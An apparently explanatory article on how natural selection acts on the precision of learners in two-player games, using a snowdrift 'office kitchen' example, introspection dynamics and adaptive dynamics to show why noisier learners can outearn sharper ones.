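# When noisy or imperfect learning is an evolutionary advantage in strategic interactions

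## What noisy learning is and how selection can act on it

A noisy learner sometimes chooses the worse of two options when revising its behaviour. Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours, including those learned this way, spread when an individual's success depends on what others do. Its models usually include a number for how closely a learner follows differences in reward, and most modellers treat that number as a constant, often the same for everybody. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) let it differ between individuals and let natural selection act on it.

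In some games, learners that compare their options badly survive selection because the other players are also learning and adapt to whomever they face. This is surprising because such a learner makes more mistakes than a precise one. Those mistakes lower its payoff, and in these models payoff determines who reproduces.

### Games, payoffs and fitness

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. The Max Planck Society's *When noisy decision-making becomes a strategic advantage* gives the example of a shared office kitchen. Everyone likes it clean but would rather someone else cleaned it. With two colleagues, each can clean (cooperate, or C) or leave the mess (defect, or D). Suppose each gets 1 if both clean and 0 if neither does. If only one cleans, the idle colleague gets 1.5 and the cleaner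 gets 0.1, because a clean kitchen is barely worth the trouble of cleaning it alone.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. One colleague cleaning while the other idles is an equilibrium, because the cleaner's payoff would drop from 0.1 to 0 if they stopped, and the idler's would drop from 1.5 to 1 if they joined in. There are two such equilibria, one for each choice of cleaner, and each colleague prefers the one in which the other cleans. Both colleagues cleaning is not an equilibrium, because either could gain 0.5 by stopping.

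Traulsen and Hauert (2008) explain in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that evolutionary game theory equates payoff with fitness, meaning reproductive success, so strategies that earn more become more common. They describe a genetic interpretation, in which individuals inherit their strategy and successful types leave more offspring, and a cultural one, in which individuals copy those who do well. Neither requires anyone to reason like the players of classical game theory.

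The kitchen is an example of a stage game, the one-shot game that two learners play repeatedly while they revise their strategies. Couto and colleagues focus on stage games with two players, two strategies and the same payoffs for both sides, and write them all in one form. The entries are the payoffs of the player who chooses the row.

| | Coplayer plays C | Coplayer plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays C | 1 | −B |
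| Player plays D | 1 − A | 0 |

Any such game fits the table as long as mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection. Subtracting the mutual-defection payoff from every entry, then dividing by the resulting mutual-cooperation payoff, leaves two free numbers. A is what a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting against a cooperator, and B is what a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating against a defector. In the kitchen example, A = −0.5 and B = −0.1, so each colleague does best by doing the opposite of the other. The signs of A and B give four classes of game (the last column leaves out equilibria in which players randomise).

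| Game | A | B | Best reply to C | Best reply to D | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | negative | positive | D | D | both defect |
| Snowdrift game | negative | negative | D | C | one cooperates, one defects |
| Stag hunt | positive | positive | C | D | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Harmony game | positive | negative | C | C | both cooperate |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The simplest example is the donation game, in which a player can give up some payoff to increase a coplayer's payoff by more. The kitchen example is a snowdrift game. A stag hunt is a coordination problem in which hunters can bring down a stag only together, so cooperating is worthwhile only if another hunter cooperates too. In a harmony game, acting in one's own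 interest also serves the common good.

The same signs determine what happens in a large population whose members inherit C or D rather than learn. By Traulsen and Hauert's classification, one strategy takes over in the prisoner's dilemma and the harmony game. In the stag hunt, the outcome depends on which strategy is common enough at the start. In the snowdrift game, the two coexist, and their formula gives the share of cooperators as B/(A + B), which is one sixth in the kitchen example. Learners need a different analysis because a single learner can play both strategies during its life.

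### Introspection dynamics

Couto and colleagues build their main model on a learning rule called introspection dynamics. Two players meet in the same stage game over many rounds. Each round, chance gives one of them an opportunity to revise. That player takes its current payoff π and works out π′, the payoff the other strategy would have earned against the same action of the coplayer. It then switches with probability

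1 / (1 + exp(−β(π′ − π))).

The parameter β, which is zero or larger, is the player's payoff sensitivity. At β = 0, the player switches with probability one half, whatever the payoffs are. In the limit of large β, the player always switches when the alternative is better and never when it is worse. A learner with a low β is noisy, and one with a high β is sharp. The S-shaped curve comes from statistical physics, where it is called the Fermi function and where, as Traulsen and Hauert note, the corresponding parameter is an inverse temperature.

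If the colleague who is cleaning the kitchen alone considers stopping, the switch would lower the payoff from 0.1 to 0, so π′ − π = −0.1. The probability of this mistake is 1/(1 + e^0.2), or about 0.45, with β = 2, and 1/(1 + e^1.6), or about 0.17, with β = 16. The idle colleague would lose more by starting to clean, because the payoff would fall from 1.5 to 1. For this loss of 0.5, the corresponding probabilities are about 0.27 and 0.0003. Even a noisy learner therefore makes mistakes with large losses less often than mistakes with small losses, and even a fairly sharp learner makes the smaller mistakes quite often. Only the product of β and the payoff difference enters the formula, so doubling every payoff has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β, and a sensitivity is high or low only relative to the size of the payoff differences.

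With two strategies, the probability of switching to a strategy whose payoff is higher by some amount and the probability of switching to one whose payoff is lower by the same amount add to one. The probability that a revising player ends up with the better strategy therefore doesn't depend on which strategy it held before, and for these games the rule coincides with the logit-response dynamics that economists study.

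The comparison holds the coplayer's action constant, so a learner considers what it would have earned just now but not how the coplayer might respond next. A "sharp" learner, one with a large β, is more precise than one with a small β but no more far-sighted, so its precision could backfire.

To find what a learner earns in the long run, Couto and colleagues treat the process as a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. The states are the four outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with the first letter for the player whose payoff is in question. For any finite sensitivities the chain settles into a unique set of long-run frequencies u, and the player's average payoff is

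u(CC) − B·u(CD) + (1 − A)·u(DC).

When both players have the same β, the frequencies of CC, CD, DC and DD are in the ratio e^(Aβ) : 1 : 1 : e^(Bβ). At β = 0, each outcome occurs in a quarter of the rounds. In a prisoner's dilemma, A is negative and B is positive, so the DD term becomes much larger than the others as β grows, and two learners with high β defect against each other almost all the time.

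### Five kinds of noise

In game theory, "noise" means several different things, and an argument in favour of one may not apply to the others.

Imprecise payoff comparison, which β measures, is an error in judging which strategy is better. An execution error is a mistake in carrying out a strategy the player has already chosen. In *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, for instance, a player who intends to cooperate defects with a small probability ε, and vice versa. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) makes the distinction explicitly. It adds noise to how a strategy is carried out but keeps the learning rule exact, so the learner moves towards higher payoffs without error, but those payoffs include the effects of execution errors.

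Deliberate exploration is trying a strategy at random without regard to payoffs. In *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009) model players who explore with some probability and otherwise compare payoffs without error, always copying a role model who earns more and never one who earns less. The researchers think exploration rates above 10 per cent are reasonable for people, since roughly a fifth of participants in experimental public goods games without punishment contribute even though keeping the money pays better. That argument is rather loose, because imprecise comparison could also lead a fifth of participants to contribute.

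Imprecise comparison and random exploration can be separated mathematically. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, add random switching to introspection dynamics and give each player its own β. In one of their examples, a donation game, a player with β = 5 can help at a cost of 0.6. Comparison alone would lead this player to help about 5 per cent of the time. When chance overrides the comparison with probability 0.05 in favour of helping and 0.15 in favour of not helping, the figure rises to about 9 per cent. Raising β without limit would drive the first figure to zero but the second only to 5 per cent, because more precise comparison does not remove random exploration.

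Slow updating means revising rarely, however good each revision is. The University of Amsterdam's *when sloppy decisions are actually smart* (2026) mentions moving slower and caring less about small gains together, as ways of shifting a burden to others. They may have similar effects, but they are different traits. Suppose a learner with β = 16 gets only half the usual opportunities to revise. For each usual opportunity, it moves up a payoff step of 0.1 with probability 0.42 and down with probability 0.08. A learner with β = 2 and the full number of opportunities moves up with probability 0.55 and down with probability 0.45. Slowness reduces both probabilities by the same factor, so the slow learner still favours the better strategy five to one but takes longer to reach it, whereas noise changes the ratio. In Couto and colleagues' model, both players get equally many opportunities, so their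 results don't involve any difference in speed.

Randomness in the payoffs is a property of the environment, not of the learner. In *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) add a random shock to the payoff table in every generation, so mutual cooperation may be worth more in one generation than in the next. They distinguish this from errors in observing payoffs, which come close to imprecise comparison, and from demographic noise, which is chance variation in who reproduces in a finite population. Because the shock is the same for the whole population, selection cannot favour individuals with more or less of it, but it can favour ways of coping with it.

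In practice one kind of noise can produce another, as when random payoffs slow people's learning without any change in the people themselves. In *The speed of learning in noisy games*, Bereby-Meyer and Roth found that random payoffs made participants much worse at learning to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though they could observe each other's past actions perfectly. When participants faced a succession of new opponents, random payoffs instead kept cooperation higher by slowing its decay.

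### Two time scales

Selection can act on payoff sensitivity only if individuals differ in it, the differences affect reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. Couto and colleagues meet these conditions by separating two processes that run at very different speeds.

The fast process is learning within a lifetime. Each individual has a fixed β and meets other members of a large population in pairs. Each pair plays the stage game for many rounds, and both players keep updating their strategies through introspection dynamics. The long-run frequencies of their strategies determine each player's average payoff.

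The slow process is selection across generations. An individual's fitness is its average payoff over all its partners, and individuals with higher fitness are more likely to reproduce. Offspring inherit only the parent's β, the precision with which it learns, occasionally with a small random change. They don't inherit a habit of cooperating or defecting. Economists have long used the same two-level design, called the indirect evolutionary approach, to study how preferences evolve.

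The separation keeps differences between learners in place long enough to matter, and it makes fitness computable. But it is an idealisation, because long-run frequencies describe learners who have played so many rounds that their starting point no longer affects the result. Two very sharp learners can stay in one equilibrium for very many rounds before either leaves it, so over a short life, who started as the cleaner could matter more than the long-run average.

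A sharper learner finds the better strategy more often, so it should earn more and leave more offspring. A still sharper mutant should do better again, so we might expect selection to push β up without limit. This holds in the donation game, where helping costs the same whatever the coplayer does. Foster and colleagues show that in such games each player's long-run behaviour is independent of the other's. Without exploration, a player who can help at a cost of 0.6 does so 35 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 5 per cent of the time with β = 5. The sharper learner saves about 0.18 per round, and its coplayer helps as often as before.

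One familiar reason to expect a limit on precision is that thinking takes effort. Traulsen and Hauert describe how economists arrived at bounded rationality, the idea that decision-makers fall short of full analysis, by considering the cost of acquiring and processing information. Such a cost could easily make selection stop at a moderate β. But the model of Couto and colleagues deducts nothing from a learner's payoff for greater precision, so saved effort cannot explain why selection still stops at a finite β in many snowdrift games. A more precise learner would always earn more against a coplayer whose action never changed, so any advantage of noisy learning must come from the way the coplayer adapts.

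## How a noisier learner outearns a sharper one in the snowdrift game

In the office kitchen, a learner with a payoff sensitivity of 2 averages 0.735 per round over many rounds, while a colleague with a sensitivity of 16 averages 0.628. The learner with the lower sensitivity is noisier and earns more, although it picks the worse option far more often. Couto and colleagues use this pair as their main example of a snowdrift game, and it is small enough to solve by hand.

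### The four states and the moves between them

From here on, the first letter of each state is the noisy player's action and the second is the sharp player's. In DC, for instance, the noisy player leaves the mess and the sharp player cleans it.

| State | Noisy player earns | Sharp player earns |
|---|---|---|
| CC: both clean | 1 | 1 |
| CD: only the noisy player cleans | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| DC: only the sharp player cleans | 1.5 | 0.1 |
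| DD: neither cleans | 0 | 0 |

CD and DC are the two Nash equilibria.

Compared with staying idle, cleaning lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 if the coplayer is cleaning and raises it by 0.1 if the coplayer is idle. Putting these differences into the switching formula gives the probability that a revising player ends up cleaning.

| Coplayer's current action | Better reply | Noisy player (β = 2) cleans | Sharp player (β = 16) cleans |
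|---|---|---|---|
| C | D | 0.269 | 0.0003 |
| D | C | 0.550 | 0.832 |

The sharp player is better in both rows, but when the coplayer is idle, even the sharp player makes the wrong choice about one time in six, because the two choices differ by only 0.1 in payoff.

Only one player revises in each round, and the two are equally likely to be picked. From CD, for example, the noisy player is picked half the time and then stops cleaning with probability 0.450, so the pair moves to DD with probability 0.225. The rest of the transition table follows in the same way. Each row gives the probabilities for the next round.

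| From | To CC | To CD | To DC | To DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.135 | 0.500 | 0.366 | 0 |
| CD | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0 | 0.225 |
| DC | 0.134 | 0 | 0.782 | 0.084 |
| DD | 0 | 0.275 | 0.416 | 0.309 |

The pair can't move directly from one equilibrium to the other, because both players would have to change at the same time. It has to pass through CC or DD, and who ends up cleaning depends largely on the probabilities of the moves out of those two states.

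### Solving for the long-run frequencies

The long-run frequencies u are the chain's stationary distribution, meaning that one more round leaves them unchanged on average. Couto and Pal (2023), in *Introspection Dynamics in Asymmetric Multiplayer Games*, show why they are unique when β is finite: every switch has some chance of happening, however small, so the players can get from any state to any other. Their formula is

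u = e(I + U − T)⁻¹,

where T is the transition table, I is the identity matrix, U is a matrix of the same size filled with ones, and e is a row of ones. It covers any number of players and strategies.

Couto and Pal give all players the same β but allow their payoffs to differ. Their model can still represent unequal sensitivities, because only the product of β and the payoff difference affects behaviour. A player with β = 16 behaves exactly like a player with β = 2 whose payoffs are eight times as large. The same rescaling works in software for two-player games with unequal payoffs, such as the simulation described in Nashpy's *Introspection Dynamics*.

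For two players and two strategies there is a shortcut. Let x be the share of rounds in which the noisy player cleans, and y the share in which the sharp player does. In the long run, revisions must leave x unchanged, so x has to equal the average probability with which the noisy player chooses to clean when it revises. The same goes for y. This gives two equations:

x = 0.269y + 0.550(1 − y)

y = 0.0003x + 0.832(1 − x)

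Their solution is x = 0.412 and y = 0.489, so the sharp player does more of the cleaning.

The payoffs also depend on how often both players clean at the same time. Just after the noisy player revises, the probability of CC is 0.269y, because the sharp player must already be cleaning and the noisy player must choose to clean too. Just after the sharp player revises, it is 0.0003x. Each player makes half of the revisions, so the frequency of CC is the average of these two probabilities, or 0.066. Subtracting it from x gives the frequency of CD, subtracting it from y gives the frequency of DC, and DD makes up the rest.

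| | CC | CD | DC | DD | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.066 | 0.347 | 0.423 | 0.164 | |
| Contribution to noisy player's payoff | 0.066 | 0.035 | 0.635 | 0 | 0.735 |
| Contribution to sharp player's payoff | 0.066 | 0.520 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.628 |

The two players earn the same as each other in CC and in DD, so the whole gap between them comes from the rounds in which only one of them cleans (DC and CD). In those rounds the idle player earns 1.4 more than the cleaner, and the noisy player is the idle one in about 7.6 per cent more of all rounds than the sharper player is.

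Multiplying x by y gives about 0.20 for the frequency of CC, three times the true value. Couto and Pal prove that this product is correct in additive games such as the donation game, where the gain from switching doesn't depend on what others do. In the kitchen, each player's best choice depends on what the other is doing, so one player's mistakes change the other's behaviour.

### Why the sharp player gives way

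Couto and colleagues explain the result by following the pair from one equilibrium, CD, to the other, DC. In CD, the noisy player cleans alone and earns 0.1. Stopping would lower its payoff by only 0.1, so when it revises, it stops with probability 0.45. Then nobody is cleaning, and either player could gain 0.1 by starting. The sharp player is more likely to act on so small a gain, with probability 0.83 against 0.55 for the noisy player. Once the sharp player starts, the pair is in DC and the noisy player earns 1.5.

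The reverse move is less likely. In DC the noisy player would lose 0.5 by starting to clean, and when it revises it does so with probability 0.27 rather than 0.45. The sharp player may also stop cleaning, with probability 0.17, but it is then more likely than the noisy player to start again.

In the transition table, the two equilibria are almost equally durable. A spell of CD lasts 4.4 rounds on average and a spell of DC 4.6. The pair spends more time in DC mainly because of where it goes after leaving each equilibrium. Nearly every departure from CD leads to DD, and from DD the sharp player starts cleaning first in 60 per cent of cases. Departures from DC lead to CC 62 per cent of the time and to DD otherwise. Taking both routes together, a pair in CD has a 13.6 per cent chance per round of leaving and settling next in DC, while a pair in DC has an 11.1 per cent chance of leaving and settling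 next in CD. In the long run the moves in the two directions must balance, so the pair spends about 1.22 times as many rounds in DC as in CD.

Precision helps when both players are cleaning. The sharp player is quicker to stop, and it gets the idle role in 58 per cent of departures from CC. It loses out only in DD, but the pair spends more than twice as many rounds there as in CC. Starting to clean in DD is correct by the standard of the learning rule, because cleaning alone earns 0.1 and leaving the kitchen uncleaned earns nothing. The sharp player would often do better to wait, because the noisy player might start first and leave it with 1.5, but introspection dynamics doesn't take that into account.

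The University of Amsterdam explains that people who care a bit less about the immediate payoff clean less often, which nudges more sensitive colleagues into doing the work. This covers what happens when nobody is cleaning the kitchen, but not when a colleague has already started. A noisy player also cares less about the effort of cleaning, so it then joins in needlessly far more often than a sharp player would. Noise is an advantage only if the first effect outweighs the second. The Max Planck Society's comparison to what psychologists call "strategic incompetence" fits less well, because the noisy player in this model isn't pretending and has no plan.

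### How much noise helps

A single ratio determines which of two players cleans more. Take the probability that a player starts cleaning when it revises in DD, and divide it by the probability that it stops when it revises in CC. For a player with sensitivity β the result is

r(β) = (1 + e^(Aβ)) / (1 + e^(Bβ)),

and solving the two equations for general sensitivities shows that the player with the larger r cleans more often. In the kitchen, r is 0.752 for β = 2 and 0.832 for β = 16, so the sharp player cleans more. At β = 0 the ratio is 1. It falls to a minimum of about 0.674 near β = 5 and then climbs back towards 1 as β grows. A player with a sensitivity of about 5 therefore cleans less, and earns more, than any coplayer whose sensitivity is clearly higher or lower.

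The following values come from the same equations, with the coplayer's sensitivity held at 16.

| Player's β | Player cleans | Coplayer cleans | Player earns | Coplayer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.416 | 0.612 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.412 | 0.489 | 0.735 | 0.628 |
| 5 | 0.307 | 0.576 | 0.882 | 0.506 |
| 10 | 0.323 | 0.563 | 0.876 | 0.540 |
| 16 | 0.454 | 0.454 | 0.727 | 0.727 |

A player who tosses a coin earns less than its sharp coplayer, and so does any player with a sensitivity β below about 1.1. Pure randomness doesn't help because it makes a player leave good positions as readily as bad ones. A player with β = 5 is more selective. When it is the only one cleaning, it stops with probability 0.38, but when it is the idle one, it starts cleaning with probability only 0.08, because stopping lowers its payoff by 0.1 and starting lowers it by 0.5. The noisier player also earns more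 in the example with β = 2, but that isn't the most favourable case for noise.

This selective carelessness depends on the payoffs. It helps because the noisy player loses little by leaving its worse equilibrium and more by leaving its better one, which means that B is greater than A in the notation of the stage game. If A and B are equal, r is 1 at every sensitivity and the two players always clean equally often. If A is greater than B, the sharp player can earn more. Suppose a dirty kitchen is so unpleasant that cleaning it alone is worth 0.5, while idling beside a cleaner is worth only 1.1 (A = −0.1 and B = −0.5). The noisy player then seldom stops when it is cleaning alone, but it often starts cleaning when its colleague already is. When both are cleaning (CC), the sharp player is more likely to stop. With the same sensitivities of 2 and 16, the noisy player earns 0.757 and the sharp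 player 0.803.

### Which sensitivity would do better

A learner can outearn its coplayer without having the better sensitivity. In a large population, selection favours noisy learners over sharp ones if they earn more against the coplayers they all meet. To work out whether they do, we need to know what happens when two similar learners meet.

When both players have β = 2, the ratio e^(Aβ) : 1 : 1 : e^(Bβ) for CC, CD, DC and DD is 0.368 : 1 : 1 : 0.819. These noisy players are in one of the two equilibria in 63 per cent of rounds and leave the kitchen dirty in 26 per cent, and each earns 0.618. When both have β = 16, the ratio is 0.0003 : 1 : 1 : 0.202. These sharp players are in equilibrium in 91 per cent of rounds, and each earns 0.727. They also swap roles less often, because their equilibria last 12 rounds on average, compared with fewer than 3 for the noisy players.

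The sensitivity table combines the four encounters. Couto and colleagues call it the supergame because choosing β is itself a game. Each entry is the row player's payoff.

| | Against β = 2 | Against β = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.618 | 0.735 |
| β = 16 | 0.628 | 0.727 |

The sensitivity table itself has the structure of a snowdrift game, because a player does better by being sharp against a noisy coplayer and noisy against a sharp one. Two noisy players waste so many rounds in mutual defection (DD) that one of them would gain by being sharp and reducing those rounds, even though it would then clean more than its partner.

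Against a sharp coplayer, a noisy player earns less than 0.01 more than a sharp player would, but lowers the coplayer's payoff by about 0.10. So more than nine tenths of the gap between the noisy player's 0.735 and the sharp player's 0.628 comes from harm to the sharp player. In a large population, only the noisy player's own gain matters for fitness.

In a large population of only these two types, meeting at random, each type would spread when rare. The population would settle at about 45 per cent noisy learners, where both types earn an average of 0.683. Everyone would be worse off than in a population of only sharp learners, where the average is 0.727, but noisy mutants could invade that population.

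With sensitivities of 5 and 15 in the same kitchen, the noisier player (sensitivity 5) earns 0.86 and the sharper player earns 0.52, a much larger gap than before. The pair spends about 54 per cent of rounds in the equilibrium that favours the noisier player and 30 per cent in the one that favours the sharper player. How long each equilibrium lasts now matters, as well as which equilibrium the players move into. A spell in the noisier player's preferred equilibrium lasts nearly 8 rounds, while a spell in the other lasts just over 5.

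| | Against β = 5 | Against β = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 5 | 0.626 | 0.857 |
| β = 15 | 0.519 | 0.720 |

A learner now does better with the lower sensitivity whichever sensitivity its coplayer has, a possibility that Couto and colleagues point out for this game. Against a sharp coplayer, the lower sensitivity gains 0.137, compared with less than 0.01 in the first table. Yet two players with β = 15 earn more than two with β = 5, because they are in equilibrium in 90 per cent of rounds rather than 74. The choice of sensitivity is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which being noisy corresponds to defecting.

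If only these two types existed, noisy learners would take over a large population from any starting mixture. If the population began with sharp learners and a few noisy mutants, its average payoff would fall by 13 per cent, from 0.720 to 0.626. Real mutations would not be limited to two sensitivity values. When Couto and colleagues let sensitivity change in small steps in this game, it rose from zero and settled around 5.58, close to the lower value in this comparison.

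## How selection sets the level of payoff sensitivity

Comparing two types of learner shows which would spread, but not the level at which sensitivity would settle under selection if it could take any value. Couto and colleagues find that level with adaptive dynamics, a set of methods for following a trait as it changes through many small inherited mutations. Biologists developed most of these methods in the 1990s, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* (Brännström, Johansson and Von Festenberg, 2013), and have applied them to bird migration and epidemics, among other problems.

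### Residents, mutants and the direction of evolution

Adaptive dynamics starts from a population of individuals, called residents, who all have the same trait value. Occasionally a mutant with a slightly different value appears. At first it is so rare that it meets only residents and has no noticeable effect on how they fare.

Let Π(y, x) be the average payoff of a learner with sensitivity y against a coplayer with sensitivity x. The invasion fitness of a mutant with sensitivity y among residents with sensitivity x is

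s(y, x) = Π(y, x) − Π(x, x).

A mutant can spread if its invasion fitness is positive and dies out if it is negative. A mutant identical to the residents has an invasion fitness of zero.

The selection gradient is the slope of s(y, x) as y increases, measured at y = x. If the gradient is positive, slightly more payoff-sensitive mutants invade and usually replace the residents, and the gradient is then recalculated at the new x. If the gradient is negative, the population moves towards noisier learning.

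Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998) set out this procedure's assumptions in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching*. Offspring inherit the trait from a single parent, mutations are small, and they are rare enough for the population to settle before the next one arrives.

Brännström and colleagues illustrate the method with a simpler trait than learning. Suppose individuals differ only in their birth rate, and crowding affects all of them equally. A mutant with birth rate m among residents with birth rate r has an invasion fitness of m − r. The gradient is 1 whatever the residents' birth rate, so the birth rate rises without limit. If a higher birth rate also raises mortality by an amount c(r), the gradient becomes 1 − c′(r), and evolution stops where one more unit of birth rate adds one unit of mortality. Payoff sensitivity carries no such penalty, so any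 limit on it must come from the term Π(y, x), which depends on how residents respond to the mutant.

### Where evolution can stop

A singular point is a trait value at which the selection gradient is zero, but evolution doesn't necessarily stop there. The point is convergence stable if a population with a nearby trait value evolves towards it, which requires the gradient to be positive just below the point and negative just above it. It is evolutionarily stable if no nearby mutant can invade once the whole population has reached it, which requires s(y, x) to have a local maximum at the residents' own value.

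Earlier work in evolutionary game theory concentrated on evolutionary stability. According to Geritz and colleagues, a serious drawback of that approach is that a population may never reach the stable value, because whether a value is evolutionarily stable is independent of whether a population evolves toward it.

| | Nearby mutants can't invade | Nearby mutants can invade |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearby populations approach it** | Evolution comes to rest | The population can split (evolutionary branching, which occurs in some stag hunts) |
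| **Nearby populations move away** | Stable if reached, but small steps lead away from it | Small steps lead away from it |

A pairwise invasibility plot shows all of this. The horizontal axis gives the residents' trait value and the vertical axis gives the mutant's. The plot is coloured wherever the mutant has positive invasion fitness, so the coloured parts of the vertical line through a population's trait value mark the mutants that can invade it. Mutant and residents are identical along the diagonal. Colour just above the diagonal means that selection favours an increase in the trait, and colour just below it means a decrease. A singular point lies where another boundary of the coloured region crosses the diagonal. The point is evolutionarily stable if the vertical line through it has no colour near the diagonal.

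The kitchen game has one singular point, at β = 5.58. The table below gives nine points from the game's plot, calculated from the two equations for how often each player cleans, with the axes oriented as in the plot.

| | Residents at 2 | Residents at 5.58 | Residents at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant at 10 | +0.038 | −0.043 | 0 |
| Mutant at 5.58 | +0.047 | 0 | +0.049 |
| Mutant at 2 | 0 | −0.055 | −0.041 |

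Neither of the other two types can invade residents at 5.58, and neither can closer mutants, whose invasion fitness is −0.010 at β = 4 and −0.016 at β = 8. A mutant at 5.58 can invade both of the other populations. Selection favours noisier learning among residents at 10, but the gradient describes only small changes. A drop to 2 is too large, so that mutant fails (bottom right entry).

The plot also shows that a mutant with a sensitivity of 5.58 would easily invade the mixture of learners with sensitivities of 2 and 16, in which both types earn 0.683. The mutant would earn 0.664 against the noisier type and 0.895 against the sharper one, or about 0.79 on average. The two types therefore coexist only as long as no intermediate mutant appears.

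### The gradient for introspection dynamics

The selection gradient can be derived from the learning rule. Suppose every resident has sensitivity β and a mutant has a slightly higher sensitivity. The mutant's choices differ a little from a resident's, and each difference alters the mutant's later payoffs. The gradient is the sum of these effects.

A revising player cooperates with probability a if its coplayer is cooperating and with probability b if its coplayer is defecting, where

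a = 1/(1 + e^(−βA)) and b = 1/(1 + e^(βB)).

As β increases, a changes at the rate A·a(1 − a) and b at the rate −B·b(1 − b). In the kitchen example, where A = −0.5 and B = −0.1, greater sensitivity makes a player less likely to clean when their colleague cleans and more likely to clean when their colleague is idle. The factors a(1 − a) and b(1 − b) are largest when a and b are 1/2 and shrink as these probabilities approach 0 or 1.

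Let Δ(C) be the long-run value of playing C instead of D when the coplayer is playing C, and Δ(D) the same when the coplayer is playing D. Both count the payoff in the current round and every later difference that the choice leads to, including the coplayer's reactions. With the mutant's action as the first letter of each state, the gradient is

G(β) = ½ { A·a(1 − a)·[u(CC) + u(DC)]·Δ(C) − B·b(1 − b)·[u(CD) + u(DD)]·Δ(D) }.

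The factor ½ appears because the mutant gets only half the opportunities to revise. The sums in square brackets are the shares of rounds in which the coplayer cooperates or defects. Because the mutant is almost identical to the residents, the frequencies u are those for two players with equal sensitivities.

We can find Δ(C) and Δ(D) by comparing a player's prospects in the four states. We write Π for the residents' average payoff.

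In DD, a player earns nothing, so it falls behind the average by Π each round. The pair leaves DD with probability b per round, so it stays for 1/b rounds on average. It then moves to CD or DC with equal probability. Being in DD is therefore worse by Π/b than having an even chance of being in CD or DC.

In CC, a player earns 1 − Π more than the average. The pair stays there for 1/(1 − a) rounds, then moves to CD or DC with equal probability. Being in CC is therefore better than an even chance of being in CD or DC by (1 − Π)/(1 − a), or worse if Π is greater than 1.

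A player earns 1 − A + B more per round in DC than in CD, and a spell of either lasts 2/(1 + a − b) rounds on average. The pair then moves to CC or DD, where two equally sensitive players have equal prospects. Compared with a player equally likely to start in DC or CD, a player who starts in DC therefore expects to earn half the product, (1 − A + B)/(1 + a − b), more in total, and one who starts in CD expects to earn the same amount less.

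Subtracting the value of DC from that of CC, and the value of DD from that of CD, gives

Δ(C) = (1 − Π)/(1 − a) − (1 − A + B)/(1 + a − b)

Δ(D) = Π/b − (1 − A + B)/(1 + a − b).

At β = 0, a and b are both one half and all four states are equally common. The gradient then simplifies to

G(0) = (3A² − 2AB + 3B²)/32.

This equals [2A² + 2B² + (A − B)²]/32, which is positive unless A and B are both zero. Selection therefore favours some sensitivity over none in every class of game, as Couto and colleagues also prove. This is because residents who toss coins don't react to anything, so a mutant can gain by comparing payoffs without provoking a response.

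The donation game provides another check. In this game B = −A, so a = b. Δ(C) and Δ(D) both equal 2A, because a choice lasts two rounds on average before the player revises again and is worth A per round, whatever the coplayer does. The gradient becomes A²·a(1 − a), which is positive at every β. Sensitivity therefore rises without limit, but ever more slowly, because a(1 − a) shrinks as mistakes become rare and a more sensitive mutant has fewer left to avoid.

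### Why the kitchen stops at 5.58

In the kitchen, Δ(C) and Δ(D) are both negative at every sensitivity in the following table. When a colleague is idle, cleaning gains 0.1 at once but loses more later.

| β | Δ(C) | Δ(D) | Effect when the coplayer is cleaning | Effect when the coplayer is idle | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.70 | −0.10 | +0.0219 | −0.0006 | +0.0213 |
| 2 | −1.42 | −0.82 | +0.0300 | −0.0058 | +0.0242 |
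| 5.58 | −2.93 | −2.33 | +0.0161 | −0.0161 | 0 |
| 10 | −4.75 | −4.15 | +0.0033 | −0.0235 | −0.0202 |

Cleaning for an idle coplayer lowers the player's payoff even at β = 0, because the coplayer may start cleaning by chance before the player revises again, making the player's work unnecessary. At β = 5.58 the loss is much larger because the coplayer reacts. Starting to clean gains the player 0.99 on average by ending a period in which both earn nothing, but it puts the player in the worse of the two equilibria. A spell there lasts 4.7 rounds and leaves the player 3.32 worse off than an even chance of either role would. The net effect is the −2.33 in the table.

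Under introspection dynamics, a learner considers only the immediate 0.1, so a more sensitive learner makes this harmful choice more often. It also more often avoids cleaning beside someone who is already cleaning, which benefits it both immediately and later. The second effect is stronger at low sensitivities, where learners still often clean unnecessarily. At β = 5.58, a revising player joins a cleaner only 6 per cent of the time, so higher sensitivity can prevent few further mistakes, and the two effects cancel.

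At the stopping point, becoming more sensitive "no longer provides an additional benefit", as the Max Planck Society puts it. Beyond that point, more sensitivity does harm. When residents have a sensitivity of 10, the selection gradient is almost as strongly negative as it is positive at the start.

Brännström and colleagues contrast adaptive dynamics, in which each successful invasion changes the conditions under which the next mutant competes, with the older view of evolution as a climb towards ever higher fitness. In the kitchen, for example, coin-tossing residents earn an average of 0.650. As sensitivity evolves upwards, the average drops to 0.615 near β = 3 and recovers only to 0.631 at the resting point. A population of extremely sharp learners would earn close to 0.8, because one of the two colleagues would nearly always be cleaning, whereas at β = 5.58 the kitchen is dirty in 22 per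 cent of rounds.

Since a sensitivity is high or low only relative to the payoffs, doubling every payoff would lower the resting point to 2.79.

### Which snowdrift games have a finite outcome

The gradient is always positive at β = 0. If it is negative for very sharp learners, it must cross zero in between, and the first crossing is convergence stable. A population starting at β = 0 is then certain to reach that crossing, which is either a finite resting point or a branching point.

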